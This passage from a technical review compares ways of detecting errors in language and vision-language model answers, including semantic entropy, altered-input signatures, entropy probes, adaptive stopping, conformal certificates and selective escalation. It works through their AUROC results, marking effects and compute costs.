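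Using embeddings can lead to the opposite mistake. "The cone is to the left of the car" and "The cone is to the right of the car" contradict each other, but they share almost all their words, and many embedding models would rate them as very similar. The best choice therefore depends on whether wrong answers tend to differ from right ones in topic or by only a single word.

Kernel language entropy, which also uses degrees of similarity, had an AUROC 0.04 and 0.06 higher than semantic entropy on the two models in the earlier table from Villani and colleagues. Comparing answers better can therefore raise the AUROC more than increasing the number of samples from five to eight.

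### How marking affects the results

Every AUROC for free text also depends on how the answers were marked. Grewal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.3. In its usual form, Rouge-L combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, in the same order, with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and is marked wrong, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If that sentence were the reference, the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would score 0.83 and be marked correct.

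This kind of marking can favour some detectors. If long answers are marked wrong more often just because they are long, any score that falls with length, such as the total log-likelihood, will seem to detect errors. Sampling scores may benefit too, since longer answers differ in more ways and the entailment model is more likely to separate them. Villani and colleagues included answer length as a separate detector. Their single-pass score beat it in 85% of the comparisons, but by only 0.085 in AUROC.

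Using a language model as the judge avoids the problem of word overlap but introduces other errors. Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, which was also one of the ten models they tested. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers marked right are really wrong, and a share $b$ of those marked wrong are really right. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

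The effect is largest when errors are rare. On the easiest datasets, the judge marked as few as 4% of answers wrong, or 20 out of 500. If 10 of those 20 were actually right, the judge would have misjudged only about 2% of the right answers, but $b$ would be 0.5. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to have an AUROC of 0.65, and a real difference of 0.10 between two detectors would shrink to 0.05.

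Differences between experiments can be much larger than differences between methods. Kang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.813 for semantic entropy on trivia answers from GPT-4o-mini, while Villani and colleagues report 0.555. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are 0.799 and 0.703. The two groups used different samples of questions and different software, and marking errors may account for part of the gap. AUROCs from different experiments therefore can't be compared, even when the models and datasets have the same names.

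It is unclear whether sampling would keep its advantage if answers were marked more accurately. Arithmetic problems offer a partial test, because a number is easier to mark than a sentence. On one such dataset, SVAMP, Ciosek and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.88 for semantic entropy with five samples, and between 0.63 and 0.65 for the log-likelihood. Marking errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But on the same dataset, Villani and colleagues found almost no difference between perplexity and the better sampling scores. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.78 on Llama-3-8B and 0.69 on GPT-4o-mini, while kernel language entropy had 0.81 and 0.69.

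The choice of single-pass score may explain much of this, because total log-likelihood, unlike perplexity, penalises long answers. The models and prompts also differed, so this explanation is only probable. To settle this, researchers would need to compare semantic entropy with both perplexity and total log-likelihood on one set of human-marked answers.

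## The case for altered inputs as diagnosis

Repeated sampling can't show what an answer depends on, because the input never changes. Altering one part of the input at a time might.

Prakash and colleagues use altered inputs for diagnosis and the ordinary confidence score for ranking, so poor ranking by altered inputs doesn't refute their approach. It should be judged by whether the model's responses to altered inputs provide information about failures that the confidence score misses.

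### Three numbers from seven or eight passes

The original answer has a confidence $c$. The four damaged copies of the image use a heavy blur, a crop to the central half of each dimension, 30% brightness, and random noise about ten times as strong as the noise Kalita and Singh used. If $f$ is the share of these copies on which the answer changes, and $d$ is the average change in confidence, the visual sensitivity is

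$$V = 0.6f + 0.4\min(2d,\,1)$$

The second number is the share of the original confidence that remains when a blank canvas replaces the image, capped at 1:

$$L = \min\left(\frac{c_{\text{blank}}}{c},\,1\right)$$

The pass that asks for a description first gives a score $g$, which is 0.5 if the answer changes, plus the change in confidence up to a maximum of 0.5. Where a pass reverses the relation in a caption, $r$ is 1 if the model gives the same answer to both versions. The third number is

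$$A = 0.4g + 0.6r$$

for captions with a reversible relation, and simply $g$ for everything else. Prakash and colleagues chose all the weights by hand.

Suppose the passes for the cone and the car turn out as follows.

| Pass | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 0.93 |
| Blurred | no | 0.60 |
| Cropped | yes | 0.88 |
| Darkened | yes | 0.85 |
| Noisy | yes | 0.90 |
| Blank canvas | yes | 0.88 |
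| Description first | yes | 0.83 |
| "Right" instead of "left" | yes | 0.91 |

One damaged copy in four changes the answer, and the confidence moves by 0.12 on average, so $V$ is 0.25. $L$ is 0.88/0.93, or 0.95. The description lowers the confidence by 0.10 without changing the answer, so $g$ is 0.10. The model answers "yes" to both "left" and "right", so $r$ is 1 and $A$ is 0.64. The signature is (0.25, 0.95, 0.64).

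The high $A$ comes from the contradiction between "left" and "right", and it suggests a problem with the relation. The high $L$ is harder to interpret because $L$ compares only the confidences, not the answers. If the blank canvas had produced "no" at 0.88, $L$ would still be 0.95. Prakash and colleagues also test a stricter version of $L$ that falls to zero when the answer changes.

A correct model can also get a high $A$. If the cone stands directly in front of the car, it is neither to the left nor to the right. A model that rejects both captions is then correct, but $r$ is still 1.

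### Predicting the failure family

The experiment's 58,440 answers come from Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL, and two versions of LLaVA built on the language models Mistral and Vicuna. Prakash and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the failure family from the confidence, the signature, or both, and tested them only on held-out answers. AUROC here measures how well a classifier ranks the members of a family above all other answers, averaged over the families.

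With all the data pooled, the best classifier scored 0.78 using confidence alone, 0.95 using the signature and 0.97 using both. But each benchmark focuses on a different type of failure, so a classifier could score well just by recognising which benchmark an answer came from. A second set of tests therefore uses one benchmark at a time and gives the classifier the answering model's identity as an input.

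| Dataset | What the classifier had to separate | Confidence | Signature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Attribute from object | 0.634 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| VizWiz | Unanswerable from answerable | 0.707 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| POPE | Object error from no failure | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| VSR | Spatial error from no failure | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.735 |

The signature does much better than confidence on the first two datasets, slightly better on POPE and no better on VSR. The meaning of these gains depends on how the researchers assigned the labels.

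### What the labels record

Prakash and colleagues describe the failure family as a label for wrong answers, with correct answers marked "no failure", but the published counts for the pooled experiment don't follow this rule. All 9,000 POPE questions are labeled "object hallucination" and all 340 VSR questions are labeled "spatial", whether or not the model answered correctly. Of the 38,364 answers in the object-hallucination family, 86.5% are right. The 11,736 answers with no failure family are all to answerable VizWiz questions, and only 45.9% are right. This group contains more wrong answers than any other.

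The pooled AUROC of 0.95 thus measures how well the signature predicts the type of question. The dataset's name predicts it better, with an AUROC of 0.976 and no extra passes. The signature probably distinguishes VizWiz partly because VizWiz answers are free text. A switch from "cup" to "mug" on a second run counts as a changed answer, whereas a yes-or-no answer can't vary in wording. Answerable VizWiz questions average 0.29 for $V$ and 0.59 for $A$, compared with 0.11 and 0.22 for the object-hallucination family.

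Adding the signature to a classifier that already uses the dataset, the model and the confidence raises the AUROC by only 0.005, from 0.986 to 0.991. Macro-F1 rises from 0.705 to 0.782, a gain of 0.078 before rounding. F1 combines the share of a family's members that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions for that family that are right. Macro-F1 averages this over the families, so a rare family counts as much as a common one. The gain must come from HallusionBench and VizWiz, because every question in the other two datasets has the same label.

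A stricter test labels every correct answer "no failure", so the classifier must detect whether an answer is wrong and, if it is, identify the error's family. This task is much closer to what a user needs.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and model | 0.743 | 0.145 |
| Dataset, model and confidence | 0.847 | 0.308 |
| Dataset, model and signature | 0.838 | 0.308 |
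| Dataset, model, confidence and signature | 0.853 | 0.348 |

The signature alone does no better here than a single-pass confidence score. Using both raises macro-F1 by 0.040, so the extra passes add some information, but far less than the pooled result suggests.

The results for individual datasets also need scrutiny. On HallusionBench, the classifier predicts whether a question belongs to the attribute or object category, and about 60% of the answers it sorts are correct. A reader could often tell the category from the question alone.

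On VizWiz, the classifier predicts whether the photograph allows an answer. The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" when it doesn't, so the original reply already works as a detector without an extra pass. In the published figures, models correctly replied "unanswerable" to 77.4% of the unanswerable questions, and the reply to the blank canvas matched the original reply on 77.9% of them. The similar rates suggest that a blank canvas almost always produces "unanswerable". If so, the 22.4% match rate on answerable questions is roughly the false alarm rate, and the original reply alone has an estimated AUROC of about 0.78, which is closer to the signature's 0.817 than to the 0.707 for confidence.

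The only possible failure on POPE is an object error, and on VSR it is a spatial error. "Diagnosis" in these two rows therefore means deciding whether the answer is wrong, which is ordinary error detection.

None of these tests measures whether, among wrong answers alone, the signature can distinguish a reversed relation from an invented object. That would be the most direct test of the claim.

Prakash and colleagues' failure detector transferred poorly to new datasets. When they trained it on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, every AUROC was below 0.5. On POPE, the AUROC was 0.201 using confidence and 0.375 using the signature. Confidence alone has an AUROC of about 0.8 on POPE, so the detector seems to have learned the opposite relationship from the other datasets. The detector transferred better to new models. With one model held out of training, the signature raised macro-F1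 from 0.558 to 0.716.

### What each number measures

The three numbers might still be useful if each pointed to a particular weakness. $L$ is the least informative because it is nearly always close to 1. Its average is between 0.91 and 1.00 for every combination of model and dataset, and it is the largest of the three numbers in 99.7% of cases.

A high $L$ doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on the wording of the question. A blank canvas contains no objects, so even a model that sees well should confidently answer "no" to every POPE question about it, which gives an $L$ near 1. On POPE, the reply to the blank canvas matched the original reply 53% to 57% of the time, roughly the rate expected if the models always said "no" to the canvas and half of their original answers were "no". The stricter version of $L$ is the largest number in only 51.6% of cases. Using it lowers the pooled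 AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.823 with the simplest classifier, so the main result doesn't depend on the saturated version.

$A$ can be misleading on spatial captions. Qwen3-VL got 87% of the VSR captions right and had an average $A$ of 0.61, while LLaVA-Vicuna got 51% right and had an average of 0.11. Under the published formula, Qwen3-VL must have given the same answer to at least 35% of the reversed captions. Only 13% of its original answers were wrong, so many of the answers with a high $A$ were correct.

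LLaVA-Vicuna's average $A$ of 0.11 is hard to explain. The model gave the same answer without the image on 96.5% of the captions, so it barely used the photographs. Such a model should give a caption and its reverse the same answer, which would put $A$ at 0.6 or higher. An average of 0.11 means that its answer changed on more than four-fifths of the reversed captions, and the paper doesn't discuss this.

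$V$ is more predictable. When Prakash and colleagues increased the strength of the four kinds of damage over three levels, the average $V$ on 10,540 answers rose from 0.13 to 0.20 to 0.25.

They also tested whether each number changes mainly under its own kind of disruption. They ruined the image, replaced the question with an unrelated one such as "What is the capital city of France?", or reversed the link between image and text, then remeasured the whole signature. Four models, four datasets and three disruptions make 48 checks, and a check passes if the intended number changes the most.

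| Disruption | Number that should change most | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Image | $V$ | 11 of 16 |
| Question | $L$ | 2 of 16 |
| Link between image and text | $A$ | 5 of 16 |
| Total | | 18 of 48 |

If the number that changed most were random, about 16 checks would pass. The five passes in the third row also mean little, because $A$ changed by 0.003 or less in each of them. The 11 passes for images involve larger changes, but in an unexpected direction, since ruining the image lowered $V$ in all 16 settings. This is probably because blurring an already ruined image removes little that the model could still use, so its answer stays the same. A low $V$ can therefore mean either that the evidence is clear or that there is hardly any.

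Prakash and colleagues accept that the numbers overlap and advise reading them together. This is consistent with their data, but the overlap makes a diagnosis such as "the model relied on the wording" hard to justify from one high number.

People also found the cause hard to identify. Three students reviewed 200 answers alongside the image, the question and the correct answer. They labelled each answer as weak visual evidence, reliance on the wording, a faulty link between image and text, a mixture, no failure or "unclear". All three chose the same label for 20.5% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.236.

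After discussion, 107 answers had a single clear cause, and 71 of these were faulty links. The most prominent number in the signature, after adjusting for each number's usual range, matched the human label in 36% of these cases, while always choosing "faulty link" would have matched in 66%. A classifier trained on the signature predicted the human label with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for confidence, but 107 examples are too few for a firm conclusion.

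### Why the signature makes a poor confidence score

Prakash and colleagues tried three ways of combining the signature and the confidence $c$ into one score for abstention. Each multiplies $c$ by a penalty that depends on $V$, $L$ and $A$.

| Score | Formula | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | $c$ | 0.783 |
| Weighted penalty | $c\,(1-0.3V-0.3L-0.4A)$ | 0.767 |
| Geometric mean | $c\,[(1-V)(1-L)(1-A)]^{1/3}$ | 0.640 |
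| Largest penalty | $c\,(1-\max(V,L,A))$ | 0.638 |

All three rank answers worse than confidence alone. Confidence did better in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, even when the best of the three was chosen separately for each combination. The largest loss was for Qwen3-VL on POPE, where the AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.702.

A penalty causes harm when it reverses a correct ranking. Suppose answer $i$ has higher confidence than answer $j$, and the penalties multiply the two confidences by $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$. The order reverses exactly when

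$$\frac{\phi_j}{\phi_i} > \frac{c_i}{c_j}$$

The weighted penalty can rank a wrong answer above a right one. For example, a right answer might have a confidence of 0.97 and a signature of (0.10, 1.00, 0.60), and a wrong answer a confidence of 0.80 and a signature of (0.10, 1.00, 0.05). The penalty multiplies the confidences by 0.43 and 0.65, which gives 0.42 for the right answer and 0.52 for the wrong one. The order changes because the ratio of the multipliers, 1.51, exceeds the ratio of the confidences, 1.21. The penalty would be useful if a high $A$ usually meant an error, but the VSR results show that it often doesn't.

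The last formula does worse because $L$ is nearly always the largest number. In those cases the score simplifies to

$$c\,(1-L) = c - c_{\text{blank}}$$

or to zero if the model is at least as confident without the image. The score then measures how much confidence the image adds. If a model correctly says that a photograph contains no dog, with a confidence of 0.99, and says the same about a blank canvas just as confidently, it gets a score of 0. The wrong answer about the cone gets 0.05 and ranks above it. The geometric mean has the same flaw, because it is also zero whenever $L$ is 1.

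These results count against three formulas with fixed weights. For abstention, Prakash and colleagues did not test a combination learned from labelled answers, but they say it might work better. Their POPE results suggest that it could, because adding the signature to the confidence helped the classifier separate right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.823 to 0.860. On VSR, the AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.735. The advice to keep altered inputs out of the ranking therefore applies more clearly to hand-made penalties than to trained detectors.

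### Methods that do improve the ranking

In *UHP Detection*, Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector for yes-or-no questions about images. A small language model turns "Is there a cat in the image?" into the statement "There is a cat in the image" and its negation. The model under test then judges whether each statement is true or false for ten altered copies of the image, and whether four rewordings of each statement are true or false for the original image. The alterations are meant to leave the meaning unchanged.

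Suppose the model originally answered "yes", then accepts "There is a cat" on all ten copies but also accepts "There is no cat" on eight. The first set of judgements agrees with the original answer every time, and the second set only 20% of the time. If the method used only the positive statement, the answer would appear perfectly consistent. The detector uses 14 such numbers, which measure agreement within each of the four groups of judgements and differences between the groups.

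The full method needs 30 runs of the image model and 3 of the language model. The table shows AUROCs for error detection on AMBER, a benchmark for invented objects, attributes and relations.

| Model | Best token-probability score | Altered inputs, 10 runs | Altered inputs, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.680 | 0.731 | 0.780 |
| InternVL-4B | 0.705 | 0.764 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.754 | 0.817 | 0.845 |

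The gains over a single pass are between 0.09 and 0.11, and ten runs provide at least half of each gain. The test set had only 400 questions, so the gains are less certain than they look. The comparison also favours the new method, because Ezzati and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each token-probability score, while their own classifier could combine 14 numbers. A classifier trained on all the token-probability scores together would have been a stronger baseline and still needed only one pass.

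The detector also depends on labelled answers from a similar dataset. On PhD, a harder benchmark, its AUROC for InstructBLIP was 0.60, below the 0.63 for token entropy, even when it was trained on PhD. For Qwen2.5-VL, a detector trained on AMBER had an AUROC of 0.68 on PhD, while the best token-probability score reached 0.74.

Altered images can also improve repeated sampling without any labels. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, take one ordinary answer and then sample ten more, each from a copy of the image with different random noise. They group the ten answers by meaning and choose a typical answer $p_k$ for each group. If $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the uncertainty is the average distance in meaning between two groups drawn at random:

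$$U = \sum_{k \ne l} w_k\,w_l\,d(p_k, p_l)$$

If six of ten answers are "pouch" and four are "bag", and the distance between the two is 0.5, the score is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 0.24. The factor of 2 appears because the sum includes the pair in both orders.

On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge as well as the image, this score reached an AUROC of 0.783 for Qwen2.5-VL, against 0.625 for average token entropy. To isolate the effect of the noise, Huy and colleagues also calculated ordinary semantic entropy with and without it. Adding noise raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma 3 and from 0.747 to 0.788 for Qwen3-VL. The number of passes stayed the same, but the model had to process the prompt separately for each altered image.

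They attribute the gain to images that the model confidently misreads. Sampling answers from the original image misses these errors because they are consistent, but adding a little noise to the image can bring out alternative answers. On VILP, which pairs questions with images that contradict the expected answer, the full method scored 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL, while plain semantic entropy scored 0.535, close to chance.

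The advantage over a single pass is sometimes smaller. For LLaVA-NeXT on OK-VQA, a similar set of questions, the eleven-pass method had an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.729 for average token entropy. This result is closer to Kalita and Singh's finding that mild alterations add little to a good single-pass score.

The usual way to alter the input to a text-only model is to reword the question. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses nine paraphrases written by ChatGPT plus the original question, so it needs at least ten answers per question. But rewording can itself introduce variation. Huy and colleagues combined several paraphrases with several noisy images, grouped the answers by meaning, and checked whether the answers in each group came from the same paraphrase or image. For Qwen2.5-VL, on average 54% of a group's answers came from a single paraphrase and 39% from a single image. Much of the disagreement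 therefore came from the wording of the question rather than doubt about the picture.

How well a detector works also depends on what makes the input difficult. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) measured how well sampling-based scores detect problems that come from the image, the question or a conflict between them. Across nine models, the source of the problem accounted for more than half of the variation in AUROC.

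A diagnosis might therefore help in choosing a detector, and it need not take seven passes. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a single blank image in place of the picture and sorts invented objects in captions by whether the model still writes the same word. When the word stayed the same, detectors that use the model's internal data did better than those that use only its output, but this was not necessarily so when the word changed.

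## The case for paying only sometimes

People who favour a middle course see options between running one pass for every answer and running seven or ten. Engineers can do the multi-pass work once, in advance, and train a predictor that needs little computation to imitate it. They can also stop sampling as soon as the estimate is precise enough, leave out alterations that add little, or run extra passes only on answers that already look doubtful.

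### Training a probe to predict the entropy

Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid sampling several answers to every question, which they said takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one. To train a probe, researchers sample several answers to each question in a training set, calculate the semantic entropy and label it high or low. They also record the model's internal activations for one answer to each question, then train a small classifier to predict the label from those activations. For later questions, the model answers once and the classifier estimates whether several answers would have disagreed.

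Training the probe requires no correct answers, because the samples provide the target. The same is true of the regression model that Bono and colleagues trained on token probabilities. Ciosek and colleagues describe the probe's target as a thresholded version of semantic entropy, so some detail is lost. Entropies of 0.9 and 2.3 might both count as high, although the answer to the second question is much less certain.

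Training pays for itself only after enough questions. If researchers draw $K$ samples for each of $T$ training questions, and the probe later replaces $k$ samples per question at an added cost of $o$, the break-even number of questions is

$$N^* = \frac{TK}{k-o}$$

with every cost measured in answers. With 2,000 training questions and ten samples each, the training takes 20,000 answers. If the probe then replaces ten samples per question and costs almost nothing to run, it breaks even after 2,000 questions. If the alternative was only five samples per question, it takes 4,000.

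These figures apply to one model. Someone comparing four models on 500 questions each would generate 80,000 answers to train four probes, but only 20,000 to sample every test question directly. A company that runs a single model can use ordinary sampling for its first 2,000 live questions, then train the probe on the results. This avoids most of the training cost because the company would have generated those samples anyway.

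Training on live questions also makes the probe less likely to meet questions unlike those it learned from, which is the main risk. Kossen and colleagues reported that their probes carried over to unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained to predict correctness, possibly because the spread of a model's answers depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on the facts and on how somebody marked the answers. But detectors trained on correctness are easy to beat on unfamiliar data. The one that Prakash and colleagues trained on three datasets did worse than chance on the fourth.

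Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, view these probes less favourably. They group them with other single-answer methods, which they consider efficient but limited in accuracy. They also propose a rival method that samples more than once.

An operator can check whether a probe still works by drawing ten samples for a random 1% of live questions and comparing the measured entropy with the probe's prediction. This adds an average of 0.1 answers per question. The check would show if the probe no longer predicts disagreement between samples, but it would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

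### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A fixed budget of ten samples is wasteful when the first two already settle the matter. Ciosek and colleagues therefore let the number of samples vary from question to question. Their estimator keeps a range of plausible values for the entropy, and each new answer updates that range. If $h$ stands for the unknown entropy, sampling stops when

$$\operatorname{Var}[h] < \gamma$$

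where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the user sets. A larger $\gamma$ accepts a rougher estimate and needs fewer samples. (The inequality printed in their paper points the other way, which must be a slip, since it would stop the sampling while the estimate was still poor.)

The variance has two sources. Even if the number of possible meanings $M$ were known, their probabilities would still be uncertain, and in practice $M$ is unknown too:

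$$\operatorname{Var}[h] = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}[h \mid M]\big] + \operatorname{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}[h \mid M]\big]$$

The first term is the average uncertainty for a given number of meanings. The second measures how much the estimate depends on that number.

The question about Australia's capital illustrates the rule. The table assumes exactly three possible meanings, so only the first term matters, and uses the same settings as the earlier example. Only the fourth row takes the probabilities of the wordings into account.

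| Answers so far | Expected entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both Canberra | 0.59 | 0.075 |
| Five, all Canberra | 0.42 | 0.062 |
| Ten, all Canberra | 0.29 | 0.038 |
| Two wordings of Canberra with a total probability of 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Three different cities | 0.91 | 0.024 |

If $\gamma$ is 0.03, an estimator that only counts matching answers needs more than ten of them to stop sampling, while one that uses token probabilities can stop after two if their wordings have a total probability of 0.90. Most of the reduction in sampling on easy questions therefore comes from the token probabilities, and users who see only the text would get a much smaller reduction. Sampling also ends quickly when the answers name three different cities, because the entropy must then be high.

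Ciosek and colleagues report that varying the number of samples makes their estimator more efficient than it already is with a fixed number.

Sun and colleagues use the same stopping rule but change how the sampling starts and continues. Ciosek and colleagues estimate the likely number of meanings from a separate training set, whereas Sun and colleagues estimate it for each question from a few initial answers. They remove each token (a word or word piece) in turn and measure how much the meaning changes. They then calculate how uncertain the model was at each token, giving more weight to the tokens whose removal changes the meaning most. Greater uncertainty at those tokens raises the estimated number of meanings.

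Ordinary sampling often repeats the same answer, which adds little information. For the later samples, Sun and colleagues instead take an existing answer, replace an important token with a likely alternative from the model's predictions, and have the model continue from there. In "The capital is Canberra", for example, the method might replace "Canberra" with "Sydney".

Forcing alternatives in this way would exaggerate the model's doubt, so the method weights each forced answer by the probability of the replacement token. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.02, the forced answer counts as 0.02 of an ordinary sample. The software can also reuse its work on the words before the replacement, which saves some computation in long answers. However, the method must measure the importance of every token, which takes many runs of a smaller model that compares sentences.

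Sun and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions. They report that, with small budgets, it needs about 50% fewer samples than existing methods for comparable detection, or improves AUROC by an average of 12.6% with the same number of samples. Because the 50% figure applies only to small budgets, it isn't directly comparable with the 41% saving that Ciosek and colleagues report.

Stopping at a variance threshold probably doesn't make the best use of samples. Suppose a system flags every question with an entropy above 0.5. If the estimate is 1.0 and is very unlikely to be wrong by more than 0.3, the decision is already clear, but the rule may still require more samples. If the estimate is 0.5, even a small error could change the decision, but the rule may stop sampling. A rule based on the probability that the entropy exceeds 0.5 would use more samples on the close cases.

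Stopping early can also make users wait longer, because each sample has to finish before the stopping rule can be applied. Five samples drawn one after another may take several times as long as ten drawn together, even though they use half the computation. Drawing two or three at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

### Leaving out some of the alterations

A diagnostic method can also use fewer altered inputs. Prakash and colleagues removed the blur, crop, darkening and noise one at a time and predicted the failure family again. The AUROC was between 0.822 and 0.824, compared with 0.828 for the full signature. Even this small loss may not be real, because the 0.828 comes from the standard version of $L$, the number that compares confidence with and without the image. The stricter version gives 0.823 with all four kinds of damage, and Prakash and colleagues don't state which version they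 used when they removed one.

Removing one kind of damage reduces the number of passes by 14%, from seven to six. The most prominent number in the signature stays the same for 90% to 98% of answers, so a system that uses that number to choose a correction would choose differently for the other 2% to 10%.

Dropping $V$, the sensitivity to image damage, may save more compute. Four of the seven passes serve only to calculate $V$, so most questions would then need three. $A$, the response to describing the image or reversing a relation, usually needs just one pass. In the pooled test, $A$ accounted for 50% of the predictive power of one type of classifier (XGBoost) and $V$ for 15%. For another (LightGBM), the shares were 36% and 22%.

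Prakash and colleagues did not test this, and the percentages are no substitute for a test, because the way credit is divided among correlated measurements depends on the classifier. A classifier can also do better on the pooled task by recognising which dataset a question came from, so $V$ could matter more for a real diagnosis.

Results from image classifiers are less encouraging. Kalita and Singh ranked trained classifiers by their average consistency score, first with all six alterations and then with fewer. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of classifier pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

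| Alterations used | Kendall's tau with the full set | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 94% |

Leaving out even one alteration changes the order of about one pair in 17. Each smaller set of alterations agrees with the full set more than two independent sets would agree with each other, because it is part of the full set.

These results are compatible with those of Prakash and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Prakash and colleagues measured how well a signature predicts a label for each answer, and their trained classifier can adjust when one measurement is missing. Kalita and Singh compared whole models by a simple average, which cannot adjust. Someone comparing the stability of two classifiers should therefore keep the full set of alterations, or at least use the same ones for both.

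The choice of alterations also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, compression changed the frozen convolutional networks' labels for 21.7% of images, while higher contrast changed 2.5%. On the retinal scans, noise changed 21.9% and compression only 2.3%. A trial on a few hundred images would show which alterations have almost no effect and can be dropped. But an alteration that often changes labels isn't necessarily a good error detector, since it may change right and wrong answers equally often.

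### A certificate from a single pass

Kalita and Singh's method lets users who need to know whether an image classifier's answer is stable skip the altered copies for some images. It uses the logit-margin threshold mentioned in the discussion of costs, and they call the result a conformal no-flip certificate. Conformal methods are statistical methods that set thresholds by ranking earlier examples.

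The calibration images need no labels. For each one, the software records the largest movement of the logits across the six altered copies, multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$:

$$R_i = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \lVert \Delta_{i,k} \rVert_2$$

By the flip inequality given earlier, none of the six alterations can change the label of an image whose margin is larger than its own $R_i$. Calculating $R_i$ for a new image would require the very passes the method is meant to save. Kalita and Singh therefore use a high value from the calibration images as a stand-in. With $n$ calibration images and an allowed failure rate $\beta$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $m$-th smallest value of $R_i$, where

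$$m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$$

For 1,000 images and a failure rate of 5%, $m$ is 951. A new image receives a certificate if its margin exceeds $\hat q$.

The guarantee follows from the ranking. A certified image can change its label only if its own $R$ is greater than $\hat q$. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its $R$ is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only 50 of those places are above the 951st, so the probability is just under 5%:

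$$P(\text{certified and some alteration changes the label}) \le \beta$$

Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 runs with frozen networks.

| Allowed failure rate | Images certified | Certified images whose label changed, as a share of all images | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | under 0.01% | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.989 | 0.826 |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.992 | 0.814 |

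The limit held in every run. In the worst run at the 5% level, 0.3% of images had a certificate and changed their label.

The guarantee covers only the six mild alterations, and it concerns whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct. About 1% of the certified answers at the 5% level were wrong. The 5% is a share of all images, and only 23.2% of images have a certificate. The guarantee alone would therefore allow up to 22% of the certified images to change their label, though the observed share was below 0.1%.

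The method's guarantee also depends on the new images resembling the calibration images. When a threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 images was applied to artificially damaged ones, it certified less than 1% of them, and none of those images' labels changed. That outcome is safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee doesn't formally cover the retinal scans either, because the calibration and test images contain different proportions of each disease.

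The method is very cautious. In the same runs, the six alterations changed the label 4.6% of the time on average, so at least 72% of images kept their label on all six copies, even if every change fell on a different image. Only 23.2% of images received a certificate at the 5% level. That share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

If every uncertified image goes through all six alterations, the average falls from 7 passes per image to $1 + 0.768 \times 6$, or 5.6. The average falls to 3.2 for the transformers on STL-10, but only to 6.9 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

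Accuracy is 0.989 on certified images and 0.826 on uncertified ones, and Kalita and Singh recommend the certificate as a low-compute filter for reliable answers. But the certificate is a threshold on the logit margin, so applying the same cut-off to the margin without certification would select the same images. Someone who cares only about accuracy can set the threshold directly on labelled examples, without using altered copies.

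### Running extra passes only on doubtful answers

The simplest way to save passes is to use the single-pass score to decide which answers deserve more. Suppose a system produces $N$ answers and escalates a share $q$ of them to a method that needs $p$ passes, counting the original answer. The first stage takes $N$ passes, and each escalated answer needs another $p-1$. Dividing the total by $N$ gives

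$$\text{overhead factor} = 1 + q(p-1)$$

If the second stage cannot reuse the original answer, each escalated answer needs $p$ new passes and the factor is $1+qp$. This applies, for example, to semantic entropy when the system generates its main answer at a low temperature and all the samples at a higher one.

The value of the method depends on the share of errors found among the escalated answers. Prakash and colleagues published error rates at several levels of coverage, from which that share can be calculated. The error rate was 23.4% across all 58,440 answers and 15.7% among the most confident 80%. Errors in the more confident group therefore made up $0.8 \times 0.157$, or 12.6%, of all answers, which leaves 46% of the errors in the least confident fifth. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares of escalated answers, with seven passes for each escalated answer.

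| Share escalated, least confident first | Overhead factor | Share of errors reached | Error rate in the latest fifth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 46% | 54% |
| 40% | 3.4 | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 4.6 | 86% | 14% |
| 80% | 5.8 | 96% | 11% |
| 100% | 7.0 | 100% | 5% |

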